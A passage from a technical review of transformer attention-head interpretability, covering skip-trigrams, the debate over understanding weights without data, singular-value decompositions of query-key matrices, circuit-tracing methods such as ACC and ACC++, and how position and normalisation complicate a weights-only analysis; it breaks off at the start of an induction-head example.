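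Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives a second, less convincing example. The model reads two names and then one of them again, and has to output the other, so after "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John". A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent, while one with two heads got every case right. Adhikari likens this to Shlegeris's argument because skip-trigrams supposedly cannot do the task. But that is true only if they ignore position. If they can depend on position, as in Shlegeris's proof, a simple sum works. Add 2 to the logit of each name in the first two places, and subtract 1 from the logit of the name in the third. John then has 2, Mary has 1, and every absent name has 0. The experiment shows that one layer with two heads is enough for the task,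 but not that the model does anything skip-trigrams cannot.

There is little published evidence on models trained on real text. Shlegeris mentions that participants in REMIX, an interpretability research programme, looked into the question. His best summary of their results is that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe the model "somewhat but not excellently", but he gives no figures. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the company's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had trained a replacement for an attention layer, with heads meant to be easier to interpret. Some of these heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers thought poor optimisation was the most likely cause, so the messiness is not good evidence against skip-trigrams.

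One commenter on Shlegeris's post listed other things that a one-layer language model probably does. A head can lower its scores with distance, so that "keep ... in" affects only nearby text. It can let one skip-trigram switch off another. It can also use the score of the marker at the start of the text to control how much repetition counts. If the marker has a score of 0 and some token has a score of 10, one occurrence of the token gets nearly all the attention, and more occurrences change almost nothing. If the marker has 5 and the token 0, one occurrence gets about 0.7 per cent and two get about 1.3 per cent, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the count. The arithmetic is sound, but these are conjectures about what trained models do.

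### Whether one can understand weights without data

Shlegeris used his example to dispute Elhage and colleagues' claim that their method puts a one-layer model into a form in which every parameter is understandable. For him, understanding a parameter means knowing its role without having to learn about the other parameters or the data, and the scores in his example cannot be understood that way. He also imagined a more realistic head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles but has no effect in computer code, where it attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read only the head's skip-trigrams would miss this difference. He argued only that nobody should rule out such heads without evidence, not that real heads work this way. He was generally sceptical of any attempt to understand models without reference to their inputs.

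A single entry in the table may mislead. Elhage and colleagues noted that a head may have a weight of zero for a token only because another head already attends to it and does the same job.

Christopher Olah, who wrote *A Mathematical Framework* with Elhage, replied that he thinks of the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared attention scores to binding affinities, which measure how readily one protein binds to another. A protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity, but it still makes sense to measure each affinity separately. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but had not realised that this could produce behaviour like the XOR example.

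The protein analogy led Olah to distinguish two kinds of description. A "global story" is like the full table of affinities. It requires thinking through many combinations, most of which may never occur, but it can predict what happens in unusual conditions. An "on distribution story" is like a list of which proteins block which others in practice. It picks out what matters but may fail when conditions change. Olah prefers global stories because he wants to know whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied. He worries more about an explanation that holds only on a narrow set of inputs than about one that is general but incomplete.

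Olah supported this with an experience from Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations, but these did not hold on the full training distribution. There, the components he had identified were doing other things, which were often their main function. Olah stresses that the investigation was very casual, and there are no published results. The example is also a weaker argument for analysing weights than it may seem, because the full training distribution that exposed the mistake is data too, so the example shows the risk of relying on narrow data.

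Olah also saw value in studying models on data. Someone reverse-engineering an ordinary program would want to watch it run, he wrote, and the same goes for neural networks. He conceded that the errors he and his colleagues had found in their token tables, such as "keep ... in bay", are errors only relative to a distribution of text outside the model. An impartial account of the mechanism would treat this example as a skip-trigram like any other, because recognizing it as an error requires knowing English. He suggested that researchers could combine the two kinds of description by starting from the global one and working out what it implies for the inputs that actually occur.

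Another participant objected that the best-known result of *A Mathematical Framework*, its description of induction heads, was itself specific to a distribution of text. Induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The participant argued that on other kinds of text, these heads also do other things by other means. Olah moderately disagreed, and thought that most induction heads mainly do induction. He based this on informally looking at how they behave on many random examples of text, which is a data-dependent method.

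Another commenter asked whether dependence on data means only that the description of a model becomes simpler once one knows its inputs. For the XOR model, that seems right. The two columns of scores, together with what each head writes, determine the output for every possible text once one applies the softmax. This includes texts outside the language, such as "CDQ", where each head divides its attention equally between C and D, and the logits of T and F are equal. But the entries cannot be interpreted one at a time. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that a one-layer model is a set of skip-trigrams, but it does not prove that weights are unintelligible without data.

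In a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and many heads, though, a description may have to be simplified to be usable. Working out every combination of tokens that could compete for a head's attention is impossible, and only data can show which combinations are common. How much a description loses by ignoring the data depends on the model, and neither side of the exchange had measured it.

The disagreement has continued. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* (2026) argues, much as Olah did, that explanations based on activations make it hard to predict how a model will behave on a different distribution. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe an obstacle to analyzing weights instead. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and the weights contain connections between them that serve no purpose. In their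 view, these interference weights are a central problem for anyone who wants to go from explaining single examples to reasoning about a model as a whole. They had turned to studying one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem.

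## Directions inside the query-key matrix and which of them inputs use

To find out how much of a QK matrix a given text uses, researchers split the matrix into simpler pieces. The usual tool is singular value decomposition, which Gross and colleagues applied to a token table. It works just as well on W_QK itself, where it needs no vocabulary:

W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + ... + σ_r u_r v_r^T

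The number of pieces, r, is at most d_head. Each piece pairs a query direction u_k with a key direction v_k, both of length 1, and has a nonnegative strength σ_k, also called a singular value. The query directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key directions, but a query direction can be at any angle to a key direction. The decomposition depends only on the product W_Q^T W_K, so the arbitrary matrix M that can change the queries and keys does not affect it.

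Putting the decomposition into the formula for the score gives one term per pair:

score = sum over k of (x_q · u_k) × σ_k × (v_k · x_k)

The directions and strengths come from the weights. The two projections, x_q · u_k and v_k · x_k, come from the input. A pair contributes nothing if either projection is zero, however strong it is. Consider a head with three pairs, and a query that can attend to two tokens, X and Y:

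| Pair | Strength | Query projection | Key projection of X | Key projection of Y | Adds to score of X | Adds to score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The strongest pair contributes nothing to either score because the query has no component along its query direction. The second pair adds 40 to both scores, which cancels in the softmax. Only the weakest pair therefore affects how attention is split between X and Y, and X gets about 400 times as much as Y. On another text the strongest pair might dominate, and we cannot tell from the weights alone which of these cases is typical.

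### What strengths and eigenvalues can show

The singular values of a QK matrix take little compute to find, even for very large models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has a d_model of 16,384, so one of its QK matrices has about 268 million entries. But decomposing W_Q and W_K separately reduces the problem to a d_head × d_head matrix, here 128 × 128, with the same non-zero singular values.

A taxonomy from 2026 uses only these numbers. For each head, it squares the strengths, divides them by their average and makes a histogram, then groups heads whose histograms have similar shapes. It covers Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models. Within each group, the average histogram is close to a gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed curves. The average shape of the histograms changes from layer to layer in ways that look far from random. In the largest Llama model, for example, layers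 33 to 48 have unusually thin-tailed distributions.

This classification is purely static, and so far its author has checked it only against the fitted curves and for statistical trends across layers. The author has not yet tested whether heads in the same group do similar work. They may not, because the method discards the directions, so two heads with identical strengths could compare completely different properties of the text.

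Eigenvalues take the directions into account. A vector w is an eigenvector of W_QK if W_QK w = λw for some number λ, its eigenvalue. If the query-side and key-side vectors both equal w, the score is λ times the squared length of w. For real λ, the score of w with itself therefore has the same sign as λ, and a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to match like with like. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the average score of a unit vector with itself within a certain plane.

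The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of σ_k (u_k · v_k) over all pairs, so it is large when strong pairs have similar query and key directions. A head can be strong even when all its eigenvalues are 0. For example, the head in the four-token model has one pair, with strength 1, query direction (1,0) and key direction (0,1). Both its eigenvalues are 0 because it matches one property with a different one.

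Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a vector has a positive score with itself, because the eigenvectors of a QK matrix are generally not perpendicular. For example, the matrix with rows (1,−6) and (0,2) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the vector (1,1) has a score of 1 − 6 + 2 = −3 with itself. The eigenvectors, (1,0) and (6,−1), are only about 9 degrees apart, and when a vector combines the two, the cross terms can outweigh the positive terms. The copying statistic that Elhage and colleagues computed from OV tables has the same weakness.

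To check only whether vectors score positively with themselves, one can average W_QK with its transpose. This leaves every self-score unchanged and produces a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular. In the example, the averaged matrix has eigenvalues of about 4.5 and −1.5, and the negative one shows that some vectors score negatively with themselves. But this check covers every possible vector, including many that the model may never produce.

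### Sparse scores in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used singular value decomposition to show how GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M pass information from early layers to later ones through low-rank subspaces of the residual stream. They chose the directions by hand, one or two in each case. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead used a rule that selects directions automatically for any input.

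They used the full-sentence form of indirect object identification, the task that Adhikari reduced to three names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified, mostly through interventions, the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. These include "name mover" heads, which attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it, and "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

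For one head, one query position and one key position, Franco and Crovella compute how much each of the 64 pairs contributes to the score. They then set aside as noise the largest group of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and call the rest the signal. For example, if the contributions are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the score is 14. The last four sum to −1, and adding the 6 would make the sum positive, so the signal consists of the 9 and the 6. Their sum, 15, is close to the full score.

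On 256 prompts, the signal usually had 20 pairs or fewer, and often just two or three. Franco and Crovella counted only cases in which a head gave more than half of its attention to one token, and left out attention to the first token, where heads often put their attention when they have nothing to do. The number of pairs fitted what was known about the heads:

- L4H11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one pair.
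- L8H6, an S-inhibition head, consistently used about six.
- L9H9, a name mover, used a larger set, but some pairs recurred often.
- L3H0, which finds earlier copies of the current token, used many different pairs. This makes sense, because recognising a copy requires comparing the whole token.

When these heads were not attending strongly to any token, they consistently used a completely different set of pairs. The scores were also sparse on 256 unrelated text snippets, so the sparsity isn't specific to the task.

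Franco and Crovella then used the signal to trace where a head's input came from. They projected the output of every earlier head onto the signal's directions, kept the heads that together made up at least 70 per cent of the total contribution, and repeated the process from those heads. Separating signal from noise made L8H6 stand out, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict, whereas without the separation many earlier heads seemed to matter to the name movers.

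Overall, the trace agreed only moderately with that account. After Franco and Crovella filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52 per cent of its heads were in the earlier circuit, and the trace included 69 per cent of that circuit's heads. Some of the disagreement may be due to errors in the trace, and some to heads missing from the earlier circuit, which is incomplete.

Interventions provide more direct evidence. Removing the signal on a single connection almost always made the model worse at the task, and doubling it generally made the model better. These changes were tiny, with the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after generally above 0.999. As a control, Franco and Crovella changed the same number of other singular directions, chosen at random. Their traces left out the MLP layers, and they thought their rule might still include too much noise.

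### From scores to causes of attention

The noise rule explains a score, but a high score alone does not lead to much attention. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) tried to explain the attention instead. For a head that attends from one token to another, they looked for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. They called this attention-causal communication (ACC).

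The softmax makes an exact search difficult, so Franco and Crovella replaced it with a linear measure, relative attention:

relative attention of position s = score of s − average score of the other visible positions

If a position gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. Removing enough of the input to bring relative attention down to zero therefore guarantees that the position gets no more than an equal share. But a position can have positive relative attention while getting less than an equal share. On the text "A C B Q" in the four-token model, with Q as the query, B has a score of 2 and the others have 4, 0 and 0. B's relative attention is about 0.67, but it gets only 12 per cent of the attention, where an equal share is 25 per cent. The method may therefore keep removing components after the token's attention has fallen below an equal share.

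The search has two stages. The first splits relative attention into singular pairs and finds the smallest set of pairs that adds up to the total. The second divides the contribution of those pairs among earlier components and again finds the smallest set that adds up to the total. Repeating the search produces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass, without altered prompts for comparison.

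Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces were consistently small, that their circuits matched earlier ones about as well as circuits from other methods did, and that intervening on the signals affected performance. They also found signals that cause heads to attend to the first token. Some of the directions involved are nearly identical in many heads, which would not be visible from studying one QK matrix at a time. This similarity suggests that the heads share a signal for when to do nothing.

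### ACC++ and differences between prompts

An improved version called ACC++ drops the linear stand-in for the softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it finds the causes of attention on one token pair:

1. Split the query-side residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each query direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
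3. Estimate how much each candidate affects the share of attention, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up a candidate's effect as it is gradually introduced.
4. Remove the candidates one by one, beginning with the most important, and recompute the attention each time until it falls below a threshold.

The procedure for the key side is similar, but it removes signals from all visible positions, because a change at any of them affects how attention is divided among them. ACC++ starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer and works backwards, tracing each component it finds in the same way.

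The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. For indirect object identification, the average sizes were as follows, where nodes are model components and edges are signals between them:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

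Across this task and two others, on gendered pronouns and comparing numbers, ACC++ reduced the number of nodes by 38 to 93 per cent. Most signals used a single singular direction. Removing the signals in the smaller circuits still stops the head from attending, but the algorithm guarantees this by continuing until it is true. The test also shows only that the head needs these signals, not that they would be enough without the rest of the input. Better evidence comes from removing some of the signals in the running model, which often changed its performance on the task while barely altering the residual stream.

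Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the token pairs in ordinary text that activated it most. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language model judge accepted its description more often for those pairs than for random ones. This was true of 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is fairly lenient, since a vague description can pass if it fits somewhat better than chance.

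Because each prompt gets its own circuit, ACC++ can show whether a model solves the same task in different ways. The prompts used 15 different wordings and two name orders. The right answer is the second name in prompts like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and the first name in prompts like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Franco and colleagues listed each circuit's edges with their singular directions and measured how much the lists for different prompts overlapped.

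In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups according to the wording. The two GPT-2 groups differed most at the name mover L9H9, which received very different query-side signals in the two cases. When the right answer was the second name, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". L8H6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", and L9H9 attended from "to" to "Kelly". When the answer was the first name, this cue did not help, and L9H9 relied on more general signals about parallel structure. The descriptions are only suggestive, but the difference in directions does not depend on them. Because the QK matrix of L9H9 is the same for every prompt, a static analysis of it could at most list both sets of directions, without showing which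 prompts use which.

A test in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese gave similar results. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model used many of the same components for all four languages, but with partly different signals. Differences between the languages' circuits correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and with distance in the language family tree (0.88). These correlations are weak evidence because four languages give only six pairs to compare, but Gemma-2 2B showed the same pattern.

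ACC++ relies on a rule-of-thumb threshold that depends on the model and dataset. It records when an MLP layer writes a signal but does not trace what caused the layer to write it, so a circuit may end at an MLP layer with much of the explanation still missing.

### Why singular directions might match features

All of these methods treat singular directions as meaningful units. But singular value decomposition produces perpendicular directions from any matrix, even a random one, and these need not correspond to features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when we should expect them to.

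In one toy model, the features can be observed directly. The model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has one attention head. Training rewards the model both for representing the features accurately and for attending when one particular feature is on the query side and another is on the key side. After training, the head had one large singular value, whose query and key directions pointed along those two features.

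A theorem explains the result. Suppose that a head has to respond to only one pair of features, x_1 on the query side and y_1 on the key side. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the query-side features. Then the trained QK matrix has rank 1, and its query direction is proportional to

(X X^T)^(-1) x_1

with a corresponding formula for the key side. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, X X^T is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular direction points exactly along the feature.

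If the features are not orthogonal, the singular direction for one feature tilts away from that feature, which reduces interference from the others. Suppose there are only two query-side features, x_1 = (1,0) and x_2 = (0.6,0.8). The formula gives the direction (1,−0.75) for x_1. This is perpendicular to x_2, so the head does not respond to x_2, but its cosine similarity with x_1 is only 0.8. The singular direction is the best direction for detecting x_1, and it differs from the direction the model uses to represent x_1.

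Heads usually have to respond to more than one pair of features, and singular directions can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, which had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, training moved the features in those pairs apart because overlapping features are harder to represent accurately. All of these features became aligned with singular directions, and the more important pairs got larger singular values.

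Real features are less evenly spread. The researchers fixed features in the toy model that were about as uneven as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, then trained only the head. The average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75, even near the most uneven level they had found in GPT-2. They count this as good alignment, but a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so a singular direction might be only a rough guide to the feature.

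In a real language model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If singular directions match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then only a few pairs of directions should contribute much to relative attention. They measured this in Pythia-160M at many points during training, in the heads known to take part in indirect object identification. The contributions were spread over many pairs early in training and gradually became concentrated, until one to four pairs were typically enough to account for the relative attention. A few pairs were also enough in trained GPT-2 in most cases.

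Randomly rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values the same made the concentration disappear. This rules out the explanation that a few large singular values make any decomposition look sparse. Some of the largest contributions came from pairs of directions with the smallest singular values, so ranking by singular value would have put those pairs last.

The count of pairs can leave out large contributions, because it adds the largest positive ones only until they reach the total. If the contributions are 10, 7, −8 and −5, the total is 4 and the count is one, even though the other three contributions are also large. The rotation test avoids this problem by using a measure that accounts for the size of every contribution. The test shows that the singular directions are special for the inputs a model receives, but not that each one represents a single meaningful property.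 Some might instead follow directions in which many features happen to partly point.

Alignment should be weaker or fail in several cases. Strongly overlapping features tilt the singular directions, as in the example above. If a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some features must share a pair, though most singular directions in the toy model still matched a feature even then. If two pairs have equal strength, rotating their query directions and key directions together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the individual directions are arbitrary. Heads that compare whole tokens, like L3H0 in GPT-2, are also poor candidates because they use most of their directions at once.

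### How many directions real inputs need

Tracing shows which directions matter on one prompt. Averaging over a dataset can show which ones hardly ever matter. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, give each singular pair an importance score:

importance = σ_k × √(query variance × key variance)

The variances measure how much the projections onto u_k and v_k differ between tokens in the same text, averaged over a set of examples. If all keys have the same projection, the pair's contribution cancels in the softmax. For each head, Sanyal and colleagues keep the fewest pairs that account for a chosen share of the total importance, delete the others, and run the model without retraining it.

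RoBERTa-base was tested on SQuAD 2.0, where it answers questions by finding the answer in a text. Keeping an average of 29 of the 64 pairs per head in the model's last four layers lowered its score only from 83.01 to 82.85 out of 100, so more than half of the directions that the weights provide in these layers were almost irrelevant to the task. Using 100 examples instead of 19,548 to measure the variances changed the score by less than 0.2.

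Ranking pairs by singular value alone worked much worse in layers 4 to 7 of the same model. On another question-answering test, the intact model scored 70.81. The score fell to 59.77 when pairs were ranked by importance, which uses data, and to 20.73 when they were ranked by singular value, even though the singular-value ranking kept about ten more pairs per head. In an image classifier, using data improved the result by less than one percentage point.

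Sanyal and colleagues also say their method identifies which layers have more directions than they need. In Llama-2-7B, they flagged layers 8 to 11. Deleting low-importance pairs there raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while doing the same in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. It is less clear how the scores lead to this choice. In the image classifier, the method removed about three times as much computation from layers 0 to 2 as from the flagged layers 6 to 8, so the flagged layers were not simply those with the most unimportant pairs. Deletion in the flagged layers also lowered the image classifier's accuracy from 81.08 to 77.94 per cent.

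The importance score can also miss pairs that affect attention. It is zero if either the query projections or the key projections have zero variance, but the softmax cancels only what is constant across keys. Suppose that every query has a projection of 3 onto some query direction, the pair's strength is 2, and two keys have projections of 0 and 1 onto the key direction. The pair then adds 0 to one key's attention score and 6 to the other's, which makes a roughly 400-fold difference in attention, but its importance is zero because the query projections do not vary. The general preference for names that Kamath and colleagues found in some heads came from query-side constants of this kind. Deleting such a pair would remove a preference that the head applies to every text. Selecting pairs by the variance of their key projections alone would keep the pair.

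## How position, normalisation and earlier layers change the weights-only reading

The formula x_q^T W_QK x_k uses one fixed matrix per head and takes the two residual-stream vectors as given. In real models, position, normalisation and the output of earlier layers all complicate this, and the usual correction for each leaves something out.

### Position vectors in the residual stream

GPT-2 learns a vector for every position and adds it to the token embedding. If e_i is the embedding of the token at position i and p_i is the vector for that position, a first-layer head computes

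score = e_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK e_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

The first term is an entry in the token table. The last comes from a similar table, with a row and a column for every position, which Elhage and colleagues obtain by multiplying W_QK by the position embeddings. This table can show whether a head gives the previous position a higher attention score whatever the tokens are. The two middle terms let a head's score for a token depend on the query's position, or its score for a position depend on the query token. A static analysis that uses only the token and position tables misses these middle terms.

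One fixed matrix can give the highest positional score to the same relative position throughout a text. Suppose that p_i = (cos ωi, sin ωi), so that each step forward turns the position vector by the angle ω. If W_QK also turns vectors by ω, the last term becomes cos(ω(i − j − 1)), which is largest at the previous token, j = i − 1, for every i. With a single ω the peak is broad and recurs after every full turn, but a head can sharpen it by combining several values of ω. Elhage and colleagues found a few mainly positional heads in their one-layer models, including one that attended to the current or the previous token.

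The position table is less reliable in later layers, because heads can copy position vectors from one token to another, as they can anything else in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare position embeddings to addresses and note that models can do arithmetic on them. They avoided this in their own models by adding the position vectors just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K, so the vectors never entered the residual stream.

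### Rotary embeddings give one matrix per offset

Rotary position embedding also keeps position out of the residual stream. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every plane has its own speed. When the head takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations matters, so the score depends on the offset τ:

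score = x_q^T W_Q^T R_τ W_K x_k

Here R_τ rotates the key back by τ steps in every plane. At offset 0 it is the identity and the formula reduces to W_QK, so the plain product is exact only for a token attending to itself.

In this example, a head has a single plane that rotates by 60 degrees per token, and the query is (1,0) before rotation. The table gives the query's scores with two keys at different offsets.

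| Key before rotation | Offset 0 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 | Offset 3 | Offset 4 | Offset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

The first pair scores 1 in the plain product but −1 when the tokens are three positions apart. The second pair appears unrelated in the plain product, but it matches better than the first at offsets 1 and 2.

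For a query (q_1, q_2) and a key (k_1, k_2) in a plane that turns by θ per token, the contribution to the score is

cos(τθ) × (q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2) + sin(τθ) × (q_1 k_2 − q_2 k_1)

W_QK contains the first bracket but not the second. Both brackets come from the weights, so two fixed matrices per plane are enough to produce the matrix for any offset. A head of dimension 128 therefore needs 128 fixed matrices, however long the text. The result is again hard to interpret, because a preference may hold at some offsets and reverse at others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compute their static interaction measure separately for each offset.

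The error from reading the plain product depends on how fast the planes a head uses rotate. If a plane turns by 0.01 degrees per token, it has turned by only 10 degrees after 1,000 tokens, and the cosine is still 0.98. In the fastest planes, the cosine can change sign within a few tokens. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) gives evidence that heads specialise by speed. In Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, it describes a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and a last-layer head that attends to the current one. Heads with such purely positional patterns relied mostly on the fastest planes, which have the highest frequencies, and heavy use of those frequencies was a very consistent way to find them. For these heads, W_QK alone omits the rotation that determines where they attend.

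If W_Q or W_K maps a direction of the residual stream to zero, rotation leaves it at zero at every offset, so the weights still show which parts of the residual stream a head cannot use. But the two residual-stream vectors alone no longer determine the score because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, rotary embeddings add positional information that the vectors do not contain.

### What folding does to normalisation

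Most transformers normalise the residual stream before every attention layer (Pre-Norm). Layer normalisation, the common version, subtracts the mean from each entry of a vector, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, a simpler version, does not subtract the mean.

Most of this is easy to absorb into the weights. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, which one can write as a matrix P, and the gains form a diagonal matrix G. If s(x) is the number that the layer divides by, the score becomes

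score = x_q^T (P G W_QK G P) x_k / (s(x_q) s(x_k)) + terms from the bias

Interpretability researchers call this folding, and the matrix in brackets replaces W_QK. As with the query and key biases, the only bias term that affects attention is the one that pairs the query-side bias with x_k.

The two divisors remain, and they depend on the input. The query's divisor is the same for every key, so it makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores from the folded matrix. A key's divisor applies only to that key and can change the order. Suppose two keys have folded scores of 6 and 5 with some query, and their divisors are 3 and 2. If the query's divisor is 1, the actual scores are 2 and 2.5, so the second key gets more attention despite its lower folded score.

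Normalisation is not a problem for a first-layer head without position vectors in the residual stream, because one can normalise each token embedding in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this for their skip-trigrams. In later layers, they treated each normalisation step's divisor as a variable weight on all the paths through that step, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. They suggested training models with batch normalisation instead, which uses fixed averages after training and so folds completely into the weights.

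### Interference through a shared divisor

A head can ignore most of the residual stream, but normalisation divides the part it reads by a number that depends on the whole stream. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) studies the consequences. Suppose that a head uses only a token's position, and that the residual stream holds position and token type in perpendicular subspaces. If the position part has length 3 and the type part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and normalising it to length 1 reduces the position part to length 0.6. If the type part instead has length 1, the normalised position part has length of about 0.95. The head's key is then more than 50% larger, although the token's position is the same.

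Menary and colleagues prove that Pre-Norm keeps such subspaces fully separate only if each part of the vector has a constant length and the parts are perpendicular to each other. The vectors in each subspace then lie on a sphere. Without normalisation, linear independence of the subspaces would be enough.

They also worked out when interference would matter. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes in the lengths of queries and keys have almost no effect until another token's score overtakes the highest. Attention then jumps to that other token, and they call this jump circuit collapse. With scores of 10 and 9, for example, the second key would have to grow by about 11 per cent relative to the first to cause a collapse. Changing the query's length without changing its direction cannot cause one.

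To estimate how sensitive trained models are, they trained small transformers to add numbers, then put random noise on the lengths of the vectors inside the heads:

- With 1 per cent noise on queries, keys and the information heads copy, in every layer, accuracy per token fell by about 10 per cent.
- With noise only on the queries and keys of heads that concentrated on one token, accuracy was stable at noise levels of a few per cent. Less focused heads caused most of the loss, though perhaps only because they were more common or more important.
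- In 1 per cent of the concentrated attention patterns, attention jumped to another token at a noise level of 11 per cent. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5 and 5.5 per cent.

In the main model, the attended vectors were fairly uniform in length, with 90 per cent within 20 per cent of the median. Menary and colleagues did not observe interference between subspaces directly. They expect a fully trained model to have learned to manage it on familiar inputs. The noise in their experiments was also independent from vector to vector, whereas real interference may not be. The experiments therefore show how much such a disturbance could matter, but not how often it occurs.

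### Fixing the divisor, removing it or moving it

Researchers analysing one input can avoid the problem by running the model and recording the divisors. Before they split a score into contributions from features, Kamath and colleagues linearise the normalisation by treating the divisor as a constant, fixed at its value on that input. Normalisation then scales every feature by the same known number, and the contributions add up to the actual score.

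But the constant is right only for that input. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, the position part has length 0.6 under the linearised account, and would stay at 0.6 without the type part. In the real model, removing the type part would reduce the divisor from 5 to 3, and the position part would grow to 1. An intervention that removes a feature can therefore change contributions that are separate in the linearised account.

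A more drastic solution is to remove the normalisation by fine-tuning the model, as in Stefan Heimersheim's 2024 paper *You can remove GPT2's layernorm by fine-tuning*, cited in Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Without the input-dependent divisors, a folded matrix would give exact scores for any two residual-stream vectors. However, the matrix would describe the retrained model, and fine-tuning can alter the heads as well as the normalisation.

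Some transformers also normalise the queries and keys themselves, after multiplying by W_Q and W_K. Researchers have studied this query-key normalisation mainly as a way to keep training stable. Leaving out the learned gains and a constant factor, the score becomes

score = x_q^T W_QK x_k / (|W_Q x_q| |W_K x_k|)

where the bars stand for length. The score is now the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, so a strong feature can no longer raise it without limit by making the key longer. The lengths in the denominator depend only on what the head itself uses, and any earlier rescaling of the whole residual-stream vector cancels out. This removes the interference that Menary and colleagues describe. They tested a variant that normalises values as well, and confirmed in theory that it needs only linearly independent subspaces. On the addition task it matched Pre-Norm on familiar problems,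 with 91.0 against 91.4 per cent accuracy, but did worse on harder ones, with 46.8 against 66.7 per cent.

With query-key normalisation, W_QK no longer determines the attention score. Take a head with d_head = 2 in which W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. A query vector (1,1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the key vectors (1,0) and (0,1). Now double the first row of W_Q and halve the first row of W_K. The product W_Q^T W_K is unchanged, but the query becomes (2,1), the keys become (0.5,0) and (0,1), and the cosines become 0.89 and 0.45. In plain attention, this would not change any score. Because two normalised heads with the same QK matrix can attend differently, an analyst working from the weights has to examine W_Q and W_K separately, along with the normalisation gains.

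### Heads that use the output of other heads

Even when position and normalisation are accounted for exactly, a token table gives only part of the score in the second layer, because the residual stream at each position also contains what the first-layer heads copied there from other positions. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. This output affects the later head's queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition, and the information it copies in V-composition. Q-composition and K-composition change where the later head attends.

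Their main example is the induction head. Suppose that a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, and that the model has to predict the next token:

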